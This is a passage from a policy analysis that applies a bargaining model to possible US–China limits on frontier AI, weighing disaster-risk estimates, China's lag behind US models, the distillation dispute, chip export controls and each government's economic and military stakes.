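As in Fearon's model, an unequal race doesn't rule out a deal, because whether one is possible depends only on the sum of the minimum shares the two sides would accept. Suppose both governments see a 15 percent chance of disaster and agree that the United States would win 80 percent of the control. The United States then needs at least 0.58 and China needs only about 0.01, so any US share from 0.58 to 0.99 suits both. This zone is as wide as in an even race. It would be narrower if only one side recognized the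 lead.

The two governments don't need to agree about the danger either. If each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, but China thinks a disaster is 40 percent likely and the United States thinks it is 15 percent likely, then any US share between 58 and 72 percent suits both. One worried government can be enough to create a zone of possible agreement, but that government gets the smaller share, which gives it a reason to hide how worried it is.

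These results depend heavily on how much a government values control. Gan assumes full control is worth four times as much as survival. If it were worth less than about 2.8 times as much, a zone would exist even if each country expected to win 80 percent and saw only a 15 percent chance of disaster.

A plain freeze might also avoid the problem of optimism, because its text would not have to divide control. Each government could believe that it would win 80 percent after the freeze, just as it would in a race. It would then value the freeze at 0.9 × 4.2 − 0.2 = 3.58, compared with 2.77 for the race, so both would sign. But one of them would later realize that it had been wrong and no longer want to keep to the terms.

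### How dangerous do experts think AI is?

Expert estimates of the danger cover most of the range in which the zone opens and closes. Roussel and colleagues' 15 percent figure is based on several surveys. In the largest, by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 percent. When the question was specifically about the same outcome resulting from humans failing to control AI, the median was 10 percent. It should have been lower, because a failure of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Different groups of respondents answered the two questions, and the mismatch suggests that many researchers don't have a firm figure in mind.

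The Forecasting Research Institute found a wider split in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 percent and about 2 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer. Rival governments may also fail to settle the question by exchanging papers, since paid forecasters with no national interest at stake couldn't settle it.

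Both studies are older than the AI systems of 2026, and neither covers a race between two countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* does use figures for a fast race, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that time. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and also tries 25 percent. These are judgments about one scenario, and someone who doubts that AI will advance so quickly has no reason to accept them.

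A government needs to know how much safer a deal would make it, and a single estimate of the total danger can't show this. Suppose the danger from a race is 3 percent, as the AI experts estimate, and a deal reduces it to 1 percent. For a country that expects half the control, the extra safety is worth 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 on Gan's scale. The deal would not be worth signing if it cost more than this in lost growth, after counting any savings from not racing. If the deal instead reduced the danger from 40 to 10 percent, the extra safety would be worth 0.9, and the country could accept a large economic loss.

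*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the governments signing such an agreement would see the danger of AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. If the chance of an AI disaster were one in three, Gan's payoffs would leave a zone of possible agreement unless both governments were almost certain of winning everything. Finke also expects governments that fear AI this much to care less about sovereignty, as governments did when they accepted international nuclear inspectors.

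Finke gives two reasons for the assumption. Leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to that from nuclear war, and governments willing to negotiate limits would probably share this view. But the signatories don't set policy in Washington or Beijing, and the second reason takes for granted that the governments want to negotiate. The assumption is sensible in Finke's paper, which is about how an agreement should end, but it is not evidence that either government is this worried today.

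### How far behind is China?

By most measurements, the best Chinese models are six to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single scale and measures how long ago an American model reached the score of today's best Chinese model. It finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

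Epoch's data show how a lead can be estimated in months and how uncertain the estimate is. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model on 1 December 2025, and the model scored 144.6. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 when it came out in April, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. However, Epoch's margin of error for the DeepSeek model runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The gap would be about five months at the top of that range and at least ten at the bottom.

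The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

In July, many Americans briefly thought that China had closed the gap in AI. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released a model called Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a public ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) covered the release and noted that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI".

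British and American government testers reached a different conclusion about cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The most capable American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did.

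UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary and didn't estimate the gap in months. The simulated network also had no defenders. Still, the tests measure a skill that matters to armies and intelligence agencies, which makes them more relevant to a government's security than a coding ranking. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that ranks second in this area can still be dangerous.

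By the end of the year, the estimates had returned to the old range. In November, Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, gave the American companies a lead of six to nine months. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lead at six and a half months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article forecast that the gap would grow to as much as nine months.

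Chinese state media describe a much closer race. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. This doesn't necessarily contradict a gap of several months, because two models can get nearly the same score on a test that is easy for both. Percentages depend heavily on the test. On the index that Tom's Hardware cites from late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65, a difference of 28 percent. The company that runs the index had recently changed its method, which lowered the Chinese models slightly.

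Epoch AI has also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure includes open models from any country, so it doesn't directly measure the gap between the United States and China. It may still suggest a smaller gap, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

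### What is a lead of seven months worth?

The share of control that a country should expect to win from a lead of several months depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly countries adopt it. If AI improves steadily and adoption is slow, the follower will have the leader's current systems within a year and will have lost little. If AI begins to speed up its own development, the same seven months could decide the outcome. In the 18-month scenario that *Agreements Have a Clock* adopts, the second half of the progress happens in roughly the last three months, so a rival six months behind would be less than halfway there when the leader finished. Two governments could therefore agree on Epoch's figures and still disagree about what would happen if they raced.

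Computing power gives the United States a stronger claim to be ahead, since companies need it to build and run AI systems. According to Epoch estimates in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, while China received less than 10 percent. China received 18 percent of the chips, but its chips were less powerful on average. The American share of computing power grew from between 60 and 63 percent a year in 2022–2024 to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

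Freedom Frequency estimates that the United States has about seven times as much total computing power as China, while 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly sixteen times. Some of the difference between these estimates may come from how analysts count the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other Asian countries. Chinese models are only seven months behind, which is remarkable given either estimate.

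China designs its own chips, and their specifications are catching up with those of Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers will still prefer to train their models on Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. One reason is that the software for Chinese chips is unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs.

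Electricity favors China, which generates more than twice as much as the United States. This advantage is of limited use while China is short of chips, but it would matter a great deal if China could make enough good chips at home. A short race would therefore favor the United States, while a long one could favor China. An American official who expects the race to end in two years and a Chinese official who expects it to last fifteen could both have good reasons to expect their own side to win. These overlapping expectations would close the zone of possible agreement, even though neither official was wrong about the present.

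The United States and China may also define victory differently. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a Chinese strategy of giving models away and spreading them through industry. Developers had built more than 100,000 models on top of Alibaba's Qwen series. If Beijing mainly wants its AI in factories around the world and Washington mainly wants the most capable system, both could get much of what they want. The formulas, which assume a single prize to be divided, would then make a deal look harder than it is.

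### What do officials say about who leads?

American officials say the United States is ahead, and some present this as the reason talks are possible. In a CNBC interview during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Chinese as "substantially behind us" but with a very advanced AI industry (The Star, *Bessent to CNBC*, 2026). Lawder, reporting on the interview for Reuters, writes that Bessent did not think the United States would be discussing AI with China if China were leading.

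He made the point more directly in June, when he said that the Chinese are willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead," according to an article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). The same article reports that Bessent called being overtaken by China the "biggest risk" of AI at the Economic Club of New York.

Bessent may be right about why Beijing entered talks. A country that expects to lose a race will accept less in a deal, and under Gan's payoffs China would accept almost any terms if it expected to get only 20 percent of the control. But the American lead also raises what Washington will ask for. At a 15 percent chance of disaster, the smallest share the United States would accept in a deal rises from 29 to 58 percent as the share it expects from the race rises from 50 to 80 percent. Staying ahead makes a deal easier only if Beijing lowers its expectations by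 about as much as Washington raises its own.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), doubts that any lead would make Washington comfortable with slowing down. Qian starts from a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. People in Washington told Qian that they wanted a larger lead for this reason, but when Qian asked how large, nobody had a clear answer.

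Qian believes the obstacle is psychological. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win, often because they mistake its plans for achievements. Official statements point in both directions. Bessent has said that China can never get ahead of the United States, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours reports. If China could never get ahead, a few months would hardly matter, and the risk Bessent considers biggest would not exist.

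The country in the lead may still have reason to worry, because leads have changed quickly in other technologies and the benchmarks may miss something. In the calculation, a United States that feared losing would expect a smaller share from the race and would therefore accept less in a deal. But American officials usually cite this fear as a reason to go faster. That makes sense if they expect China to ignore any agreement, or if the only slowdown they consider is a unilateral one.

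Chinese officials claim near parity with the United States. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, China's commerce ministry refers to the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. It also says that some Chinese models already lead the world.

Some of the people who build those models have been more cautious. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20 percent. If China's leaders privately share his view and Washington puts its own chance of winning at 80 percent, the two sides agree about the race and the zone is wide. If China's leaders instead believe the commerce ministry and put their chance at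 50 percent, the two estimates add up to 130 percent. At a 15 percent chance of disaster, both would still accept a US share between 0.58 and 0.71. That zone would disappear if the loss from pausing were 0.5 instead of 0.2, because the United States would then need at least 0.66 and China at least 0.38, which add up to more than 1.

Whether a deal is acceptable to each government depends on its private estimates of the danger and of who is ahead, which neither publishes. We can't read these estimates directly from public statements, because a ministry answering threats of sanctions has reason to sound confident, and an American official who wants more money for AI has reason to sound alarmed.

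### Why does the distillation dispute matter?

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. It lets a company copy some of a stronger model's abilities without repeating all the work behind them. The two governments spent much of 2026 arguing about whether Chinese companies had done this with American models, a question that matters for judging who would win a race.

The White House made the accusation early in the year. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that it became more heated after the release of Kimi K3 in July, when the Trump administration threatened to act against Chinese companies. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies and the American models that each had allegedly copied. The agencies said that distillation was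 central to how these companies built their models, according to The Next Web.

China denies the American charges. Its commerce ministry said, in a statement translated by CSET, that there is no evidence for them and that many US companies have distilled Chinese models for their own research. A day after the advisory, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that China's progress came from its own scientific strength and from open cooperation. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), also records her calling the allegations false and urging the two countries to cooperate more on AI.

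The Next Web points out that Mao did not answer any of the specific claims about the six companies, but her silence is weak evidence because foreign ministries rarely debate technical details. There is also good evidence that Chinese companies do original work. USCC, which has no reason to flatter Beijing, credits them with advances in model design and training that the whole industry now uses. Chinese companies could easily be doing original work while also drawing on American models, and it is still unclear how much of their progress would continue if they lost access to those models.

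Gan's model shows why the proportion matters. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which covers everything it learns from the leader. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of whatever gap remains, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs longer to catch up than the original lead would suggest. Let u be the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. The catch-up time is then the lead multiplied by

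(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

The table applies this formula to Epoch's average lead of seven months.

| Share of China's progress that comes from US advances | Time for China to catch up if the US stops |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| 50% | 9.7 months |
| 80% | 14.1 months |

Gan's example uses a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, both from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The diffusion share of 81 percent was calculated to fit those two numbers, not measured. Diffusion also includes published research, open software and engineers who change jobs, so it would not fall to zero if distillation stopped. The formula assumes that research continues at a constant speed, but growing computing power would shorten all of these times.

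If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, a halt is less risky for Washington, because China would slow down soon after the United States did. Beijing would also give up less than it seems to by agreeing to a halt, since China would lose much of its progress whenever the Americans stopped, even without an agreement. If Chinese companies can advance on their own, an American pause gives them a real chance to overtake the United States. Beijing would give up that chance if it stopped too, so it would expect more in return.

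But dependence can also make a deal harder by raising what each side expects without one. A follower that copies can race at lower cost. If racing cost China 0.4 instead of 0.8, then at a 15 percent chance of disaster and with even chances of winning, the smallest share it would accept would rise from 0.29 to 0.40. American officials who believe China is dependent can cut off access and let the lead grow instead of negotiating, so they will expect more from a race. Chinese officials who believe their country is self-reliant see no reason to expect less.

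We may eventually learn which side is right. Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation in October, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is having difficulty with such measures. If Chinese models keep pace anyway, the American argument that they depend on American models becomes weaker. But Washington also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in the same months, so if the gap grows to nine months, it will be hard to tell whether Chinese developers were held back by a lack of American models or of American chips.

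## What would Washington give up by accepting limits?

Accepting limits on frontier AI would mainly risk Washington's lead over China. American officials see that lead as a source of military strength and economic growth, and they gave up chip sales and strained a trade truce in 2026 to protect it. The government doesn't publish what it expects from a race, so we have to infer its reservation value from its strategy documents and actions.

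### Is the lead a means or an end?

The White House's *Winning the Race* (July 2025), usually called the AI Action Plan, describes a contest for global dominance in AI. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The lead is therefore a means to those benefits, but the plan doesn't define how large a lead would be enough. In practice, this makes the lead a goal in itself, much as it was for the people in Washington who couldn't tell Qian how big a lead they wanted.

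The 2025 plan also recommends that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research into controlling AI systems. It therefore treats some of the dangers as serious, but as problems for Americans to manage at home. It calls for the United States to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy for the Department of War (January 2026) puts even more weight on speed. It includes projects to develop new ways of fighting with AI, to build AI agents that help commanders plan campaigns and strike targets, and to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of public release. He argues that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, which doesn't always do what its users intend.

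A mutual pause would leave much of this program intact, because the US armed forces could keep adopting models that already exist. They would lose the better models they expect later, and so would China's armed forces. How much the United States would lose on balance depends on whether it could have put those models to use faster than China.

The National Defense Strategy, also from January 2026, states a more modest aim: to deter China through strength and prevent it from dominating the United States or its allies, without seeking to dominate China. A government with this aim could accept rough equality in AI if it trusted the inspections. A government that wants dominance would refuse any terms that let China catch up, though it might accept a freeze that preserved the American lead. Both aims come from the same administration, so we can't tell from the documents alone which one would decide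 its response to an offer.

President Trump's own statements are closer to dominance. On 29 November 2026, he said the United States was "10 years ahead of anybody" because of Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced AI chip on the market, according to Anews' *Trump says Nvidias new chips could make its Blackwell AI chip obsolete* (2026). Ten days earlier, he called AI "almost completely good".

If Trump believes both claims, the American reservation value is very high. Suppose the United States expects to win all of the control in a race and sees a 10 percent chance of disaster whether or not the countries race. Under the payoffs from *Agreements Have a Clock*, it would demand at least 83 percent of the control in a deal. If China saw the same danger, it would accept the remaining 17 percent only if it expected to win no more than a third of the control by racing, so Chinese officials who claim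 near parity would refuse.

### How do chip controls protect the lead?

American companies design the best AI chips, and Washington uses export controls to keep China's supply smaller and older than America's. In 2026 it loosened these controls for one older chip and tightened them for computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The loosening began on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, as JD Supra describes. The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports for the Commerce Department, put the policy into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS previously denied such sales by default and now reviews each application individually.

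An exporter has to show that sales to China won't delay any American orders and that the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who rents the chips. An independent American laboratory must also confirm the chips' performance. For each product, the exporter can ship China at most half as many units as it ships to customers in the United States. BIS justifies the policy as necessary to maintain American "technological superiority", and intends the conditions to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

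The 50 percent cap is a rule about relative gains, like Grieco's formula. If American customers buy a million H200s, Chinese customers can buy up to 500,000. Washington was therefore willing to let China gain something in return for money, as long as China gained less than the United States.

Nvidia's older chips brought in $2.4 billion from China in the quarter that ended in October, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. A 25 percent fee on all those sales would have come to $600 million, a small sum for a government. Officials who accepted so little probably thought the H200 would do little to narrow the gap, or saw other benefits in keeping Chinese developers on American hardware. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China and told investors to expect no revenue there.

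Controls on shipments left a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent American chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The administration moved to close this gap on 16 November with a new rule, which BIS (2026) described as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. The limit also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre owner must get permission before starting to rent that much computing power to a Chinese company,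 according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Leading developers train their models on clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so the limit is less than 1 percent of what a frontier project uses. Washington is trying to slow China's AI industry as a whole, exempting only the systems that recommend products and videos. The United States could therefore keep most of these controls under an agreement that covered only frontier training, although Beijing might ask it to give them up.

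The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that its controls did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had supported a bill to give it this authority. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not. The rule also removes a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That leaves American policy even more dependent on controlling hardware.

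Trump has suggested that the ban on Blackwell sales to China is temporary. In a Fox News interview from Shenzhen, he said he would allow them in "two years or three years", when American companies have something better (The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*). His term ends in January 2029, so the decision could easily fall to his successor. The remark also shows that he is willing to let China have a chip once it no longer helps China catch up.

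Many members of Congress want tighter export limits than Trump does. Three bills are close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Eastland notes Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December, the last Senate chairman whose approval they needed agreed to include them. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales, the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict sales of the equipment that China needs to make its own chips.

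As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licenses by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he wanted. Even so, the bill would make it harder for a president to relax export controls quietly.

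### What would a delay cost the economy?

The largest American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and they expect future models to earn much of it back. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. He cautioned that the economy would not have stalled without it, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

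A pause could also reduce the savings of shareholders, including people who have never used a frontier model. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If new frontier models add half a percentage point to annual growth, delaying them by one year would leave output about $150 billion lower each year until the country catches up. But businesses are still learning to use existing models and would continue to do so during a pause. If half of the growth came from wider use of existing models, the loss would be $75 billion a year. A government that expects AI to transform the economy within a few years would estimate a far larger loss.

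Chipmakers, AI developers, data centre builders and their investors would bear most of the early losses, which gives them a strong reason to lobby against limits. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, told Nvidia's chief executive that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his earlier bill on chip exports. That bill would only have given American customers the first chance to buy chips bound for China. A limit on developing new models would threaten much more of Nvidia's business.

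The government is also making it easier to build energy and infrastructure projects. On 3 December Trump signed a law to speed up their permits, which his officials say could lead to $1.5 trillion in energy investment. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the White House expects the law to enable more data centres. The more data centres companies build, the more assets would lose value in a pause, though data centres could still earn money by running existing models.

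### Who in the United States would support limits?

Some of the pressure to slow down comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay in favor of pacing frontier development. He claimed that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If so, the lead has another use, as time to spend on safety, and someone can consistently favor both a slower pace and tight chip controls. But a seven-month lead would allow very little slowing unless China slowed down too.

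The White House has also reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. The accord does not commit the government to any limit on what the country develops, and it places no obligation on Chinese developers.

The American public is more willing than the government to slow AI development. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The question was about American rules, and people might answer differently if it mentioned losing to China.

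In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills. The new permitting law addresses that complaint by making data centres pay for the extra power they need, but it does not limit what developers build inside them.

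Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, are more open than Trump to regulating AI, and some Republicans agree with them. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models. If it passed, American companies would already be following some of the rules a deal might require, so the deal would impose fewer new restrictions on them.

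Democrats are at least as strict as Republicans about selling chips to China. Elizabeth Warren supports all three export bills. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Support for export controls grew in November after a scandal over Nvidia's links to a Singapore company that may have diverted chips to China.

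The administration is divided over how hard to press Beijing. The announcement of the November rule unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict sales to the Singapore company. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China and said he understood both sides.

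Bessent is also one of the main advocates of talking to China about AI. His position is consistent if, as he says, China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead. This means Beijing can't count on the officials who want talks to offer looser controls.

A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, or 67 votes if all 100 senators are present. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so they would need at least 11 Republicans even if every Democrat voted yes. An ordinary law approving an agreement would be easier to pass. It needs a majority in the House and normally 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so four Republican senators would be enough if every Democrat supported it.

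The president can make some agreements, such as an incident hotline, without a vote in Congress. But a later president can abandon them, as Trump abandoned President Obama's nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. And to enforce a limit on private developers, a president would probably need new powers from Congress. Beijing would have good reason to offer less in return for an American promise that might not outlast the president's term, which ends in January 2029.

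### Which terms does Washington leave open?

Trump gave his clearest public answer on 19 November, when he said at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI, short for superintelligence, is his administration's term for AI in general. He also said he didn't want to destroy the technology's "tremendous potential", according to the transcript in The Daily Jagran (2026).

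Taken literally, this would rule out any limit. But Trump also said that AI has "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful" with them. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of AI (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The two countries had already agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. Washington may accept these measures because none of them slows development.

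Trump objects to rules that would restrain American companies, but not to all international agreements on AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is a strong reason to reject a unilateral limit or one that lets China catch up, but a weaker reason to reject a mutual limit that preserves America's lead.

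His speech may also be partly a bargaining position, since a leader who sounds unwilling can ask for more. The export rule is better evidence of what Washington values, because imposing it risked Chinese retaliation. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi Jinping, during a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

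| Possible term | American position in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about serious AI incidents | Accepts | Agreement with China in September |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Open | Bessent's speech |
| Keeping human judgment in command | Open in principle | Bessent's speech |
| Similar safety rules in each country | Divided | FRONTIER Act; Trump's reluctance to add guardrails |
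| Mutual limit that preserves the US lead | Opposed in public, but not by the reason given | Trump's remarks in September and November |
| Equal limits on computing power | Very unlikely | AI Action Plan; 50 percent cap on H200 sales |
| Global regulator | Excludes | Trump's speech in Shenzhen |

Even a limit that preserved the lead would not appeal to a government that sees no extra danger in racing, because the government would lose growth and gain no safety. Suppose the United States expects to win full control either way and, disaster risk aside, a pause leaves it 0.5 worse off than a race on Gan's scale, where survival is worth 1 and full control another 4. It would then accept the pause only if it thought racing raised the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points.

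## What would Beijing give up by accepting limits?

Beijing would mainly give up its chance to catch up with the United States. Limits would do less harm to its current economic plans, which depend mostly on wider use of existing models. How much the lost chance matters depends on whether China's leaders want superintelligence at all, and on whether they think an agreement would keep China in second place permanently. As with Washington, the evidence comes from plans, spending and official statements.

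### Why does the Party worry about AI?

Since 2014 Xi Jinping has organised security policy around the "overall national security concept", which treats the economy, culture and technology as parts of national security. Its foundation is political security, meaning the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power. A party with this priority has strong reasons to fear AI that it can't control.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, explained some of these fears in an essay of 13 September 2026. His main concern, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, is that "hostile forces" will use deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to spread political rumours and divide society. He also warned about foreign intelligence agencies that use AI to collect data, and about models that find and exploit software flaws. David Cowhig's *2026: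 PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), a translator's summary, adds that cheap, convincingly human text could threaten the Party's leadership if it were produced on an industrial scale.

A limit on frontier AI would do little to stop bots and deepfakes, since anyone can already download models good enough to make them. It would help more against attacks on software, where British and American testers found the best American models well ahead of Kimi K3. Most of the adversaries Chen has in mind are abroad, so this benefit to China would come from American restraint. Beijing could therefore gain from a mutual limit even if it doubted that AI would ever escape human control.

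Chinese officials have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 lists systems that copy themselves and try to seize control from humans among possible future risks. But this is one item in a long list, and Chen's essay suggests that political stability and foreign threats rank higher.

Concern for political control also makes foreign inspection harder for Beijing to accept. To check a limit on training, inspectors might need access to data centres that also hold state data and trade secrets, which Chen accuses foreign agencies of trying to collect. China does admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to some of its civilian nuclear sites, but it chose which sites to offer. It would have less choice under an AI agreement, because prohibited training could take place at a site it kept closed.

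### What would the armed forces lose?

In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government described "intelligentized" warfare as the emerging form of war. Chinese strategists use the word for war in which AI helps armies find targets, plan operations and control drones faster than people could alone. Elsa Kania, an American specialist who reads the Chinese military press, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some officers hoped AI would let China overtake the United States, and that some expected combat to become too fast for human decisions.

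China's diplomats defend military AI in general and object to particular uses. Shen Jian, the disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting in June 2026 that military use of AI was an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University (2026). At the Security Council in 2025, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu called for preventing weapons that kill without human intervention (CoinGeek, *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*). Xi and Trump have since agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

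None of this shows whether China's armed forces would accept a limit on the models themselves. A mutual limit would also hold back the American military, which could make it worth accepting for a force that expects to remain behind for years, but officers who still hope to leap ahead would see it as ending their chance to do so.

### What does the economy need from frontier AI?

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its AI Plus plan in August 2025. Colville's *Is Chinese AI Now Safer Than US AI?* describes a ten-year effort in six areas: science, industry, consumption, individual well-being, governance and global cooperation. The plan aims for more than 70 percent of these sectors to use AI devices, agents and apps within two years. The Party's Central Committee, in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, likewise called for China to lead in the industrial use of AI and for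 extraordinary measures to master chips and other core technologies.

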